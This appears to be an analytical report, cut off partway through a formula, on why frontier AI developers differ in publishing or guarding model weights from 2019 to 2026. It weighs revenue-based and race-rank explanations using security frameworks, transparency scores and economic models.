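# Why frontier AI developers chose different security and openness postures, 2019 to 2026

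## What the developers chose between 2019 and 2026

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are the American-owned OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, France's Mistral, and China's DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. They build similar products with similar techniques but have made very different choices about what to publish, who gets access to their models and how heavily to guard them. Anthropic has never released a Claude model for download, while Moonshot lets anyone download its best model. Meta kept its newest model closed in April 2026 and had changed course again by October.

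A developer's openness posture is which model weights, training methods, code and safety findings it shares with outsiders. Its security posture is what it does to stop people stealing or leaking its weights, methods and systems, including limits on its own staff.

### What a developer can publish and cannot take back

Security and openness postures both concern a model's weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that it learns in training and that encode what it can do. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained in a study of how to protect weights that they are worth stealing because they are the product of the vast computing power, data and research used to train a frontier model. A thief who has a copy needs only the model's basic structure and enough computing power to run it, at a cost the study put below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word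 or a piece of one).

An open-weights model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a recent example with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, that can run on high-end Apple desktop computers. The weights alone are not enough to rebuild a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires.

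Weights are an ordinary computer file, so once a developer releases them, it cannot delete other people's copies, see what people do with them, or stop people from retraining the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. RAND left published models out of its study because there is no value in securing one copy of a file that everybody can have.

With an access model, the developer keeps the weights and offers the model only through its own app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer can then choose its customers, log requests, refuse some of them, raise the price or switch the model off. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity model to vetted users in November 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety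 Index* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026. Such an order can work on an access model, but if Anthropic had published the weights, it could have suspended only its own service, not the copies other people held.

Keeping a model's weights private does not keep all of its ability private, because rivals can still copy part of it through distillation. They send the model a great many prompts, collect the answers and train a weaker model of their own to produce similar ones. RAND counted mimicry as a risk alongside theft, and its recommended defences include a cap on the number of queries from any one set of credentials.

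### Openness and security can move in opposite directions

A single scale from open to locked down cannot describe every developer, because a company can tighten its security while becoming more open. OpenAI did both in the summer of 2025. In July, press reports described much stricter rules inside the company about which employees could see sensitive projects. In early August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weights language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

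A developer's openness posture covers access to both its model weights and information about its models, and a developer can provide much more of one than the other. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published three times since 2023, scores AI companies on 100 items of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, credited Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, with 60% of the items on risks and 80% of those on safety mitigations for Claude 4, but none of the items on the computing power behind the model. DeepSeek, whose R1 model anyone can download, received 44% on computing power, the third-best result of thirteen companies, but 20% on both risks and mitigations. Wan and colleagues use "openness" only for access to weights and call access to information "transparency".

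Openness affects security in one respect, because a developer has no reason to guard a model it has published. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes the rule in Meta's safety framework for models of moderate risk: "Security measures will depend on the release strategy." But a developer that publishes one model usually has unpublished models too, along with training methods and customer data, and it still has to decide which employees may see them.

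### Why outsiders see little of security

RAND defined five levels of security for model weights, based on which attackers a system could probably stop. Level 1 stops only trivial attackers, level 2 stops most opportunistic professional hackers, level 3 stops crime syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 4 stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies. Level 5 would plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but in 2024 RAND judged that it was not yet attainable.

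The higher levels are inconvenient as well as expensive. At level 3, staff may use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the company runs a programme against insider threats. At level 4, it bans unauthorised devices and gives its security team the power to resist pressure from other parts of the business. The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels: some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state operation. The scale is therefore a fair common vocabulary, but it is less reliable for predicting which attackers would get in.

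Methods are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identified 44 ways to steal the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, and proposed five security levels for protecting them, parallel to those for weights.

Anyone can check whether a model's weights are online, but nobody outside OpenAI can check who inside the company has access to a given folder. Developers have good reason to keep the details of their defences private, and a company may not notice or announce a theft. A year without a known theft is therefore weak evidence of strong security, since a poorly defended company could also have been lucky. Outsiders rely on indirect measures of security, all of them imperfect.

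The closest substitute is the safety framework, a public document in which a developer sets danger thresholds and promises stronger safeguards or security for models that reach them. Each threshold is a measured level of capability, such as real help with making a biological weapon. METR found twelve companies with such policies in December 2025, and eleven of the policies covered the security of weights. The promises differ in kind. Anthropic listed the attackers it meant to withstand, including criminal groups, corporate spies, its own employees and the less targeted state programmes. Google DeepMind recommended a RAND security level for each threshold, from 2 to 4, and added that the whole field would have to adopt level 4 together. For its most dangerous category, Meta promised to limit access to a small number of experts and to prevent theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially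 practicable".

The companies that made these promises can rewrite them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model neared a danger threshold. Those pledges were about pausing, not securing model weights, but companies made both kinds of promise in the same kind of document.

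The Transparency Index has one item on weight security, which gives a point to developers that disclose their measures against theft or unauthorised release of their weights, whether or not those measures would work. Eight of thirteen companies earned the point in 2025. Wan and colleagues compare this with an earlier count, which found that eleven of the sixteen companies that had pledged security measures to the Biden administration had published nothing about them by the end of 2024. The two groups of companies are different, and Wan and colleagues add that their own questions prompted some of the new disclosures.

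The index is a better measure of openness, though its average scores are hard to compare across years. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but 55 of the 100 items were new and several others had become stricter, which explains part of the drop. Rankings are a safer guide. Of the six companies present in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023 and last and second-last in 2025. Among the developers most relevant to this report, Anthropic scored 46 in 2025, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31, Mistral 18 and xAI 14. (One passage of the 2025 paper gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only 46 and 31 fit its published averages.) Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that DeepSeek, at 32, and Alibaba, at 26, did poorly despite their open weights. Moonshot was not among the thirteen companies scored.

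For the other scorecard, the AI Safety Index of July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Alibaba a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Moonshot was again not graded. None of the indicators deals specifically with guarding weights, so an F is weak evidence about a company's security. The grades may also put open developers at a disadvantage. One indicator covers how well companies protect their safeguards from being undone by fine-tuning, the further training that users can do on a model, and a developer can hardly prevent that once it has published the weights. Mistral made a broader version of this complaint in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, arguing that customers of open models can build in their own controls.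 Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba also did not answer the institute's survey, so the experts had less evidence about those four.

### Nine developers in December 2026

The percentages are the shares of items that Wan and colleagues credited to each company's main 2025 model. The first percentage covers details of the model (its size, structure and origins), and the second covers the computing power used in training.

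| Developer | Weights of best model | Weights of weaker models | Methods published | Known security commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Open (gpt-oss) | 0% / 0% | Required practices, from access control to audits, for models it rates "High" |
| Google DeepMind | Private (Gemini 4) | Open (Gemma) | 0% / 11% | Recommended RAND levels 2 to 4, depending on the threshold |
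| Anthropic | Private (Claude Fable 5.2) | None | 25% / 0% | Higher security standard in force since May 2025, covering criminals, corporate spies and insiders |
| Meta | Private (Muse Wonder) | Open (Muse Spark Open) | 75% / 22% | Only a core research team may reach high-risk models |
| xAI | Private (Grok 4 series) | Open, for old models (Grok-1, Grok 2.5) | 0% / 11% | Framework includes weight security |
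| Mistral | Open (Mistral Large 4) | Some open, some private | 0% / 0% | Signed the EU's Code of Practice for AI; no full safety framework |
| DeepSeek | Open (V4 Pro) | Open | 75% / 44% | No published safety framework |
| Alibaba | Private (Qwen4-Max) | Open (Qwen 3 and others) | 75% / 11% | No published safety framework |
| Moonshot | Open (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Open (Kimi K2, K3) | Technical reports; not scored | None in METR's 2025 list |

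Some of these entries were only weeks old in December. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta meant to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. When Lambert (2026) surveyed the field on 17 October in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Mistral had announced Large 4 but had not yet released its weights; The Next Web reported the release later that month. Sebastian Raschka, who tracks open models, dated the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to 4 November. Bloomberg reported in mid-November that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights.

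The percentages are older and require more caution. Meta's 75% is for Llama 4, an open model, and may not apply to the Muse line. Mistral's zeros are for Medium 3, which the company sold only through an API.

Five of the nine developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba) now publish the weights of weaker models and sell access to their strongest, though xAI's open models are old. Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their best models, and only Anthropic publishes none. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability, which Mozilla reproduced, were closed and the next four were open.

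All five American developers have made some written commitment about the security of their weights, while none of the other four had published a full safety framework, according to reviews by METR and the Future of Life Institute. This matters less for Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot, because the weights a framework would protect are already public. Alibaba keeps its best model private, so without a published framework outsiders have no basis for judging how well it protects the weights.

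### Twelve changes

The same companies had different security and openness postures a few years earlier. Twelve shifts stand out. "Looser" and "tighter" compare a developer with its own earlier practice, so a company can become looser and still be more closed than its rivals.

1. 14 February 2019, OpenAI, tighter: it released a small version of its language model GPT-2 and held back the full one until November.
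2. 11 June 2020, OpenAI, tighter: it offered GPT-3 through an API and kept the weights.
3. 14 March 2023, OpenAI, tighter: its report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and computing power.
4. 18 July 2023, Meta, looser: it published Llama 2 for commercial use, having offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers.
5. 17 March 2024, xAI, looser: it published the weights of Grok-1, until then an access model.
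6. April 2025, Google DeepMind, tighter: press reports described a stricter internal review of research papers, with long delays for the sensitive ones.
7. 22 May 2025, Anthropic, tighter: it put its higher security standard into force with the launch of Claude Opus 4.
8. July 2025, OpenAI, tighter: press reports described new limits on what its staff could see and reach.
9. 11 July 2025, Moonshot, looser: it published the weights of Kimi K2, after keeping earlier flagship models private.
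10. 5 August 2025, OpenAI, looser: it published the weights of gpt-oss.
11. April 2026, Meta, tighter: it launched Muse Spark as an access model.
12. August to October 2026, Meta, looser: it returned to open weights, and released Muse Spark Open on 15 October.

Seven of the changes tightened a company's posture and five loosened it. Only two, Anthropic's standard and OpenAI's internal limits, concern security, probably more because outsiders can see so little of it than because companies rarely change it. The dates for Google DeepMind's review and OpenAI's internal limits are those of the press reports, so the changes may have begun earlier. OpenAI accounts for five entries and Meta for three, while Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have none, so an explanation that fits OpenAI and Meta well can look stronger on this list than it is.

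### What there is to explain

There are five competing explanations for the developers' choices. The first is revenue, with companies giving away what they do not sell. The second is that developers open their models when they are behind in the race and close them when they lead. The third is that companies follow their founders' beliefs. The fourth is that the decision lies with governments, which regulate AI developers and also buy from them. The fifth is that developers become more restrictive after thefts and leaks, or when their own tests show that a model has become dangerous.

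Each of these has to explain both why developers differ at the same moment, as Anthropic and Moonshot do in December 2026, and why a single developer changes. It may explain one well and the other poorly. A lasting trait, such as what a company sells or what its founder believes, may explain a lasting difference, but it cannot by itself explain a reversal. Mark Zuckerberg ran Meta in both April and October 2026, so an explanation of Meta's return to open weights has to identify something that changed in those six months, which could include his own opinions.

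## The view that firms give away what they do not sell

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside Llama 3.1, the largest model Meta had released. He gave several reasons for letting anyone download it. Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as its apps already depended on Apple's phones. He expected rivals to match any single model soon, so releasing one would give up little advantage. He also wrote that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers had adopted them as a standard. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) quotes his most direct reason: "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta earned almost all its money from advertising, so publishing Llama cost it no sales.

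The revenue explanation applies that reasoning to every developer. A firm that sells access to a model gives away its product when it publishes the weights, because any company with enough chips can then sell access to the same model without having paid to train it. A firm that sells advertising, chips or cloud computing loses no product and may gain business, because good free models give people more reason to use what it sells. On this view, the heads of Meta and OpenAI could hold identical opinions about openness and still choose differently.

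Firms that sell access to their models could lose a lot of revenue by releasing the weights. *Patience on AI*, an industry analyst's newsletter, put Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI's at close to $50 billion a year (Patience, 2026). Most of that revenue comes from people and companies paying to use models whose weights they cannot get.

### The economics behind it

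Economists call two products complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as cheap printers do for ink. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, used the idea to explain why software companies were helping to write programs that anyone could copy. Hewlett-Packard, for instance, had released some of its own code to help volunteers adapt the free Linux operating system to its machines. Lerner and Tirole compared this to giving away the razor to sell the blades, which in Hewlett-Packard's case were consulting services. They argued that such a release pays when the company expects it to raise profits on a complementary product by more than the profit it could have made by selling the code. A company that is too small to sell the code successfully, or is losing to a market leader, gives up little by releasing it and so meets this condition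 easily. The explanation based on rank in the race starts from the same point.

Older research asked who profits from an invention that others can copy. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, describes how the British company EMI introduced the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. Teece's answer depends on appropriability, which is how well an inventor can keep imitators from taking the profits. A company can protect a secret formula such as Coca-Cola's but can barely protect a mathematical method. Where copying is easy, the profits tend to go to whoever controls the other things needed to bring the invention to customers, such as factories, distribution and support. These complementary assets, as Teece called them, overlap with complements but include things a company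 may never sell separately, such as a sales force.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied Teece's framework to generative AI. They argued that patents protect AI models poorly but secrecy protects them well, at least for now, because a developer can withhold the weights, the details of the training data and the craft knowledge of its staff. They also listed six complementary assets that large companies could keep to themselves:

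- computing power;
- the capacity to run a model for many users;
- safety procedures;
- benchmarks;
- private training data;
- the feedback that users generate.

A company that holds enough assets such as computing chips can publish a model and keep its advantage. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, which Azoulay and colleagues valued at about $10 billion. Publishing Llama's weights did not give anyone else those chips, and Meta still decided how to train the next version.

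Azoulay and colleagues expected a few large companies to dominate, and thought the best hope for open models might be a "rogue" giant that opened its models for its own advantage. Such a company could build outsiders' improvements into its products, make its model the standard beneath its paid services, improve its reputation and attract researchers who wanted to publish. They had Meta in mind, but doubted it would keep its models open if openness conflicted with its wider goals. They pointed to Google, which had at times tightened its control over the nominally open Android phone system. Meta's closed release of Muse Spark in April 2026 suggests the doubt was reasonable.

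Leisten (2025), whose theoretical paper Jamison and Yu summarise, found that a developer can do better by opening its model when complementary services such as hosting or business partnerships are profitable enough and outsiders' applications increase demand for those services. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, called this motive "strategic market openness" and treated it as a kind of outsourcing, in which the developer leaves other firms to find uses for its model.

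### An invented example

Two imaginary companies with made-up revenues illustrate the comparison. Firm A sells access to its model and has a small complementary business, meaning one that benefits when more people use AI. Firm B sells no access but has a large complementary business, such as advertising or cloud computing. Suppose that publishing the weights would cut Firm A's access revenue by 70% and raise its complementary revenue by 50%, but would raise Firm B's complementary revenue by only 5%.

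| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from access | 8 | 0 |
| Revenue from complements | 2 | 40 |
| Change in access revenue | −5.6 | 0 |
| Change in complementary revenue | +1 | +2 |
| Net effect of publishing | −4.6 | +2 |

Firm A loses 4.6 by being open, even though its side business gets ten times the percentage gain that Firm B's does. Firm A would break even only if its side business grew by 280%. Firm B gains from any growth in its side business because it has no access revenue to lose.

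The 70% matters most for Firm A, and nobody knows the real figure. One piece of evidence suggests it could be much lower. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, and Azoulay and colleagues found that 30% of the language models that startups and academic groups had introduced by the end of that year were built on it or its direct descendants. Customers still kept adopting the paid models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But LLaMA was weaker than the best paid models, so we can't infer much from the episode about what OpenAI would lose by publishing its own best one.

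Firm B's side of the example also has a weakness, because the 5% increase comes from the existence of a good free model, whoever made it. If another company publishes one that is just as good, Firm B gets much of the benefit without paying for training. Lerner and Tirole saw the same problem in software and expected companies to limit their subsidies for open projects unless the beneficiaries formed a consortium. The argument therefore better explains why a company would publish a model it has already built for its own use than why it would spend billions on a model in order to publish it. Zuckerberg's reasons fit the first case, since Meta also wanted Llama for its own apps.

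### Why a seller of access might open its model

The invented example treats publication as a single decision with fixed percentages. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026), a theoretical paper, models a developer that also sets a price and has to consider how to keep its customers. In this model, a company that relies on access fees sometimes does best by being very open, which complicates the simple version of the revenue explanation.

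The model has two periods. In the first, a developer is the only supplier and chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness. Its customer is a company that adapts the developer's AI model into a product, such as a coding assistant. In the second, a rival appears with a low fee, and the customer decides whether to switch.

Publishing weights, documentation and tools makes a developer's model cheaper to adapt, so the customer builds a better product, uses the model more and pays more in fees. But the customer can reuse some of that material, which makes a rival's model cheaper to adapt later. The customer's experience works in the developer's favour, because a team that has spent months with one model knows how it behaves and where it fails, and in the basic version of the theory that knowledge is useless with any other model.

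In the second period, the customer's cost of adapting the original model falls with its experience, and its cost of adapting the rival's falls with the openness the developer chose earlier. When the two charge the same fee, the customer stays if

*k* × *Q* ≥ *η*

where *Q* is how much work the customer put into its product in the first period, *k* is how much each unit of that work lowers its later costs, and *η* (eta) is the developer's first-period openness. In other words, the customer stays if what it has learned privately is worth at least as much as what the developer has made public. This leaves the developer with three strategies worth considering:

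- **Harvest.** It charges the high fee, opens fully, earns as much as it can in the first period and lets the customer leave.
- **Defend.** It charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to make the customer stay.
- **Dominate.** It charges the low fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns a lot. The customer will then stay even if the developer is fairly open.

The most profitable strategy depends on *k*, and optimal openness first falls and then rises as *k* increases. When experience counts for little, keeping the customer would require so much secrecy that the developer prefers Harvest. As *k* rises, the customer becomes worth keeping, and the developer switches to Defend and becomes much less open. At higher values still, experience makes the customer so unlikely to leave that the developer can open up again under Dominate.

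The numbers behind one of Xu and colleagues' charts show how much openness can change with the developer's strategy. Openness there can range from 0 to 1.5. When *k* is 0.2, Harvest earns the developer 7.81, all in the first period, while Defend earns 7.92, with 4.17 in the first period and 3.75 in the second. The developer therefore chooses Defend for a slightly higher total and sets openness at about 0.33 instead of 1.5. At a *k* of about 0.24, it switches to Dominate, and openness jumps from about 0.4 to 1.1.

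To predict a company's openness, the revenue explanation must therefore account for whether the company expects to keep its customers and why they would stay, as well as whether it sells access. However, the theory holds the quality of competing models fixed, so it does not cover a developer that is pulling ahead or falling behind. It also assumes that there is a single customer and that only the developer sells access to its model. In practice, other companies can host a model once its weights are public. MIT Sloan reports that the economist Frank Nagle compared these hosts to Red Hat, which built a business on supporting Linux without owning it. If many hosts compete, a Harvest developer could not charge a high fee for long.

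Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a company's behaviour alone does not show which strategy it is following, because differences in quality or marketing could produce the same pattern. As a better test, they propose giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then measuring how much more cheaply the experienced teams adapt that model and a rival's to new tasks. They also found that if customers can carry part of their experience to a rival, switching is easier, so the developer finds it harder to keep them and the Dominate strategy can stop being worthwhile.

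### Estimating what openness is worth

Jamison and Yu tried to measure the motives of companies that have already published weights. They used Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, to count how many developers built on each of 95 open models every month from July 2023 to October 2025. The models came from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. They also scored each model's openness from 0 to 1, using its documentation on six points: weights, licence, training data, architecture, fine-tuning and ease of running it.

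Jamison and Yu first estimated how openness affects adoption. More open models attracted more developers, but this advantage shrank as model quality rose and disappeared at a quality score of about 0.43. The median model scored 0.17 and the best 0.58, so openness helped most models. They then compared 62 pairs of successive models from the same companies. An extra hundred developers building on one model was associated with an improvement of about 0.05 in the quality of the next. They attribute this to companies studying how outsiders adapt a model, what data they use and where it fails, then improving the next version. The estimate is only weakly significant, and popular models may have better successors for other reasons, such as a larger budget.

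Finally, Jamison and Yu inferred the companies' reasoning with a structural model, a set of equations describing how a profit-maximising company would choose. They looked for the values that best fit the companies' real choices, assuming that each company opened its models up to the point where a little more openness would cost as much as it brought in. The benefits could come immediately, from the business that new adopters bring, or later, through better future models. The immediate benefits covered less than half of the costs. Since the companies had chosen to be that open anyway, Jamison and Yu concluded that long-term value made up the difference.

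That conclusion depends heavily on how Jamison and Yu estimated the costs of openness, which nobody can observe. They assumed that each adopter was worth 2.5 units to a company in the short run, and chose the cost curve that best reproduced the companies' actual openness. When they used that curve to estimate the short-run value, they got about 0.03, roughly one-eightieth of what they had assumed. They considered repeating the process with each new estimate until the assumed and estimated values agreed, but the calculation was unstable. Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 changed the size of the estimates enormously, but each time the estimated short-run value was far below the assumed one and long-term value accounted for most of the benefits. The finding that long-term value matters more is therefore more reliable than any of the numbers.

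Jamison and Yu inferred even the general finding by attributing to long-term value whatever short-term benefits could not explain. If a company were open because its founder believed in openness, or because its government encouraged it, their method would count that motive as long-term value too. They also assumed that greater openness brings in more adopters without changing how much each adopter spends on complementary services, which rules out one way openness could pay immediately.

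Every model in Jamison and Yu's study has downloadable weights, so each received full marks on that point. The study therefore compares more and less generous open releases, such as those with permissive and restrictive licences. It provides little direct evidence on why a company would publish weights at all, and none from a company that never has, such as Anthropic.

The results for individual companies are a better test of the revenue explanation. Of the four companies estimated separately, only Alibaba showed a clear short-run return, at 0.62 for Qwen. Meta's estimate was 0.07 and Mistral's was 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero, and DeepSeek's was too imprecise to interpret. These results roughly fit the explanation for Alibaba, which can rent computers to people who want to run Qwen, and for Meta, which has no cloud business. They fit less well for Mistral, which also sells services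 around its models.

### Chips, cloud computing and services

The revenue explanation is clearest for companies that sell what an open model needs to run. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that weights are "inert" without inference, the computation that produces answers. The model is free to download, but whoever downloads it must buy or rent chips to use it.

Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the money, according to Mozilla's figures in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, an article from Mozilla's side of the debate. If both figures are right, open models earn roughly a twelfth as much as closed ones for the same amount of work. That gap hurts companies that depend on income from open models but benefits those that sell the computing power behind them.

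Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, is the best example. The newsletter A Letter a Day puts Nvidia's planned investment in open-weights models at $26 billion and calls the strategy "layer defense", in which a company with a strong position in one layer of an industry pays to make a neighbouring layer cheap so that nobody there gains power over it. This is a commentator's interpretation, not Nvidia's account, but Nvidia has a plausible reason to worry. Patience noted that Microsoft's new Maia 300 chip would make Microsoft less dependent on Nvidia. If a few large companies controlled all the good models, they could move more of their work to their own chips, whereas thousands of smaller companies running open models would mostly have to buy chips from someone else. Nvidia is also large enough to overcome the free-rider problem, since it would collect a big share of any increase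 in chip sales.

In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter in favour of open weights, which more than 200 organisations eventually signed. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* notes that OpenAI and Google signed within a day, leaving Anthropic as the only major AI company that had not. OpenAI and Google both sell access to their models, so their support for open weights does not fit the revenue explanation well. But signing a letter gives up much less than publishing a flagship model, and both companies already give away weaker models, so their signatures are less informative than their releases. Not every company close to Nvidia acknowledges money as a motive, either. Poolside, a model developer in which Nvidia has invested, recently rebuilt its strategy around open models, and its co-founder described the decision as ideological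 in comments to the technology newsletter Newcomer.

Amazon owns the largest cloud-computing business, so the explanation predicts that it would want free models for its customers to run. On 1 December 2026 it released Ergo, a model with downloadable weights. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Amazon also sells access to Claude through its cloud and is a large investor in Anthropic, so it can profit whether customers choose the stronger model or the cheaper one. But Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, which is a different reason from selling more cloud computing. The timing is also hard to explain by revenue alone, because Amazon had the same cloud business in December 2024, when it launched its Nova models without publishing their weights.

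Mistral is closer to Red Hat. It has no advertising or chip business to support its models, and earns money by helping companies use them, for example by setting them up on a customer's own computers. Other companies can offer similar help, and Mistral can use licences to limit that competition. Jamison and Yu gave full marks for licensing to a small Mistral model that anyone could use commercially, and none to Mistral Large 2411, whose research licence prohibited commercial use. Anyone could download and study the large model, but a business that wanted to use it had to deal with Mistral. In May 2025 Mistral went further with Medium 3, which it sold only through an API. These choices fit the revenue explanation well, because the company kept the most control over the models that customers were most likely to pay for.

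### Whether any choice could refute it

Critics of the revenue explanation can say that it fits every choice after the fact. Almost any large company sells something that would benefit from cheap AI, so publishing a model can be explained as a way to help those sales, and keeping it private as a way to sell access. Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes described forces in both directions in a 2009 theoretical paper on software. Opening part of a product lets users improve it but also creates a free competitor. An explanation that includes both forces needs to specify when each will be stronger.

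Google is a difficult case for this view. It earns most of its money from advertising, rents out cloud computing and designs its own AI chips, so it resembles Firm B more than almost any other developer does. Yet it publishes only the weaker Gemma models and keeps Gemini private. A defender of the view can answer that Google also sells access to Gemini, and that Gemini helps its search engine and cloud business compete with rivals. That may well be true, but then predicting Google's choice requires estimating how much it would lose in access fees and exclusivity by releasing Gemini, and how much a free Gemini would add to its other businesses. Outsiders can only guess at both amounts.

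The explanation is easier to test if its supporters set some rules before looking at what a company did. They could count only products the company already sells or has announced, and leave out the unobservable value of a future "ecosystem". They could also apply the argument to individual models, since a company may sell one and give away another. And they should expect a change in openness to follow a change in how the company earns money. By these rules, Anthropic's refusal to publish weights and Meta's publication of Llama support the explanation, while Google fits it only partly at best. Meta's changes of course in 2026 are harder to explain, because Meta was mainly an advertising company in both April and October. A supporter would have to show that its plans for selling AI had changed.

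### What revenue can explain about security

A second objection is that the explanation was built to account for openness and covers security much less well, though it does make one useful prediction. Teece observed that a company can rely on a trade secret only if it can sell the product while keeping the technology behind it hidden. Selling access to a model makes that possible because customers see the answers but not the weights. A company that sells access therefore has a commercial reason, which an open developer lacks, to guard its weights and disclose little about how it trained them.

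The transparency scores fit this view fairly well. OpenAI, and Mistral with its API-only model, scored far below DeepSeek on model details and computing power. Part of the gap is automatic, because anyone who downloads a model can see its size and structure. The computing power used in training is not visible in the weights, so the gap there is better evidence that firms chose what to disclose.

Revenue is a poorer guide to how strong a company's defences should be. A developer loses sales if a competitor steals its model or a thief posts it online, but if an intelligence agency quietly keeps a copy or a criminal group uses it for cyberattacks, much of the harm falls on other people. A company that cared only about revenue would spend enough to prevent the first kind of theft and too little to prevent the second. A purely commercial company would also want to stop most of the attackers that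 Anthropic named in its 2025 security standard. But Anthropic put the standard into force because of danger, when it could no longer rule out that a new model would help people make biological weapons.

Timing is also a problem for this explanation. Rising revenue can explain a gradual increase in security, since the same theft would cost more each year, but it does not easily explain sudden changes. OpenAI had sold access to its models since 2020, but press reports of its strict new limits on staff date from July 2025.

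## The view that firms open their models when they are behind

The rank explanation starts from the fact that a developer's rank can change within months, while its main source of income usually takes years to change. When a developer's best model trails several rivals, few customers will pay much for access to it, so the developer gives up little by publishing the weights. It gains users, free improvements, interest from researchers it would like to hire, and some influence over the tools that other people build. When its model leads, publishing the weights gives rivals what customers were paying for. Lerner and Tirole made a similar point about software companies that are losing to a market leader.

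This explanation and the revenue explanation make the same prediction for many developers, because a company with a leading model usually sells access to it. Their predictions differ for a company whose business stays the same while its rank changes. If revenue determines its posture, the posture should stay the same. If rank does, the company should close its models as it catches up with the leaders and open them again as it falls back. Meta's changes of course in 2026 are therefore an important test.

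Meta's earlier release of Llama 2, in July 2023, fits the rank explanation easily. In SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the largest Llama 2 model averaged 39.9 across four tests and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7, on a scale where the best result of the period counted as 100. Meta could hardly have charged much for access to Llama 2. But it also had no paid-access business to protect, so the case does not help distinguish the two explanations.

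### Habibi's test on 86 models

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, tested this view on 86 language models from a catalogue maintained at Stanford. All of them had scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing earns about 25 out of 100. Habibi took each model's score and subtracted the score of the best open model available when it came out. The result is the model's lead over what customers could already get for free, so a model could trail OpenAI's best by a wide margin and still have a large lead.

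For each extra 10 points by which a model led the best free alternative, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to have opened it. A model 25 points ahead was therefore about 20 percentage points less likely to be open than one 5 points ahead. Once Habibi accounted for the lead, a model's absolute score made almost no difference. For-profit developers were 18 percentage points less likely than others to open a model with the same lead. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 points more likely to do so than other for-profit developers, which puts them roughly level with non-profits. This fits the revenue explanation, since all three have large businesses that cheap AI could help.

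The study is weaker evidence on whether a change in rank leads a company to change its policy. Habibi compared models from different developers without controlling for each developer's fixed habits. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models closed for some other reason and happened to build the best models, the estimate would look much the same. Habibi points to GPT-3, which was far better than any open model when OpenAI withheld its weights in 2020. But OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 at the same time, so that decision fits the revenue explanation too.

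### Why a small lead favours openness

Habibi also built a theory of the choice, in which a company owns some of the many software products that could use a language model. By opening its model, the company gives up licence fees for good, but outsiders then improve the model, which raises the profits of the company's own products. If the model's quality is *q* now, its quality in the next period is

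open: *q* + *ψK* + *φL*

closed: *q* + *ψK*

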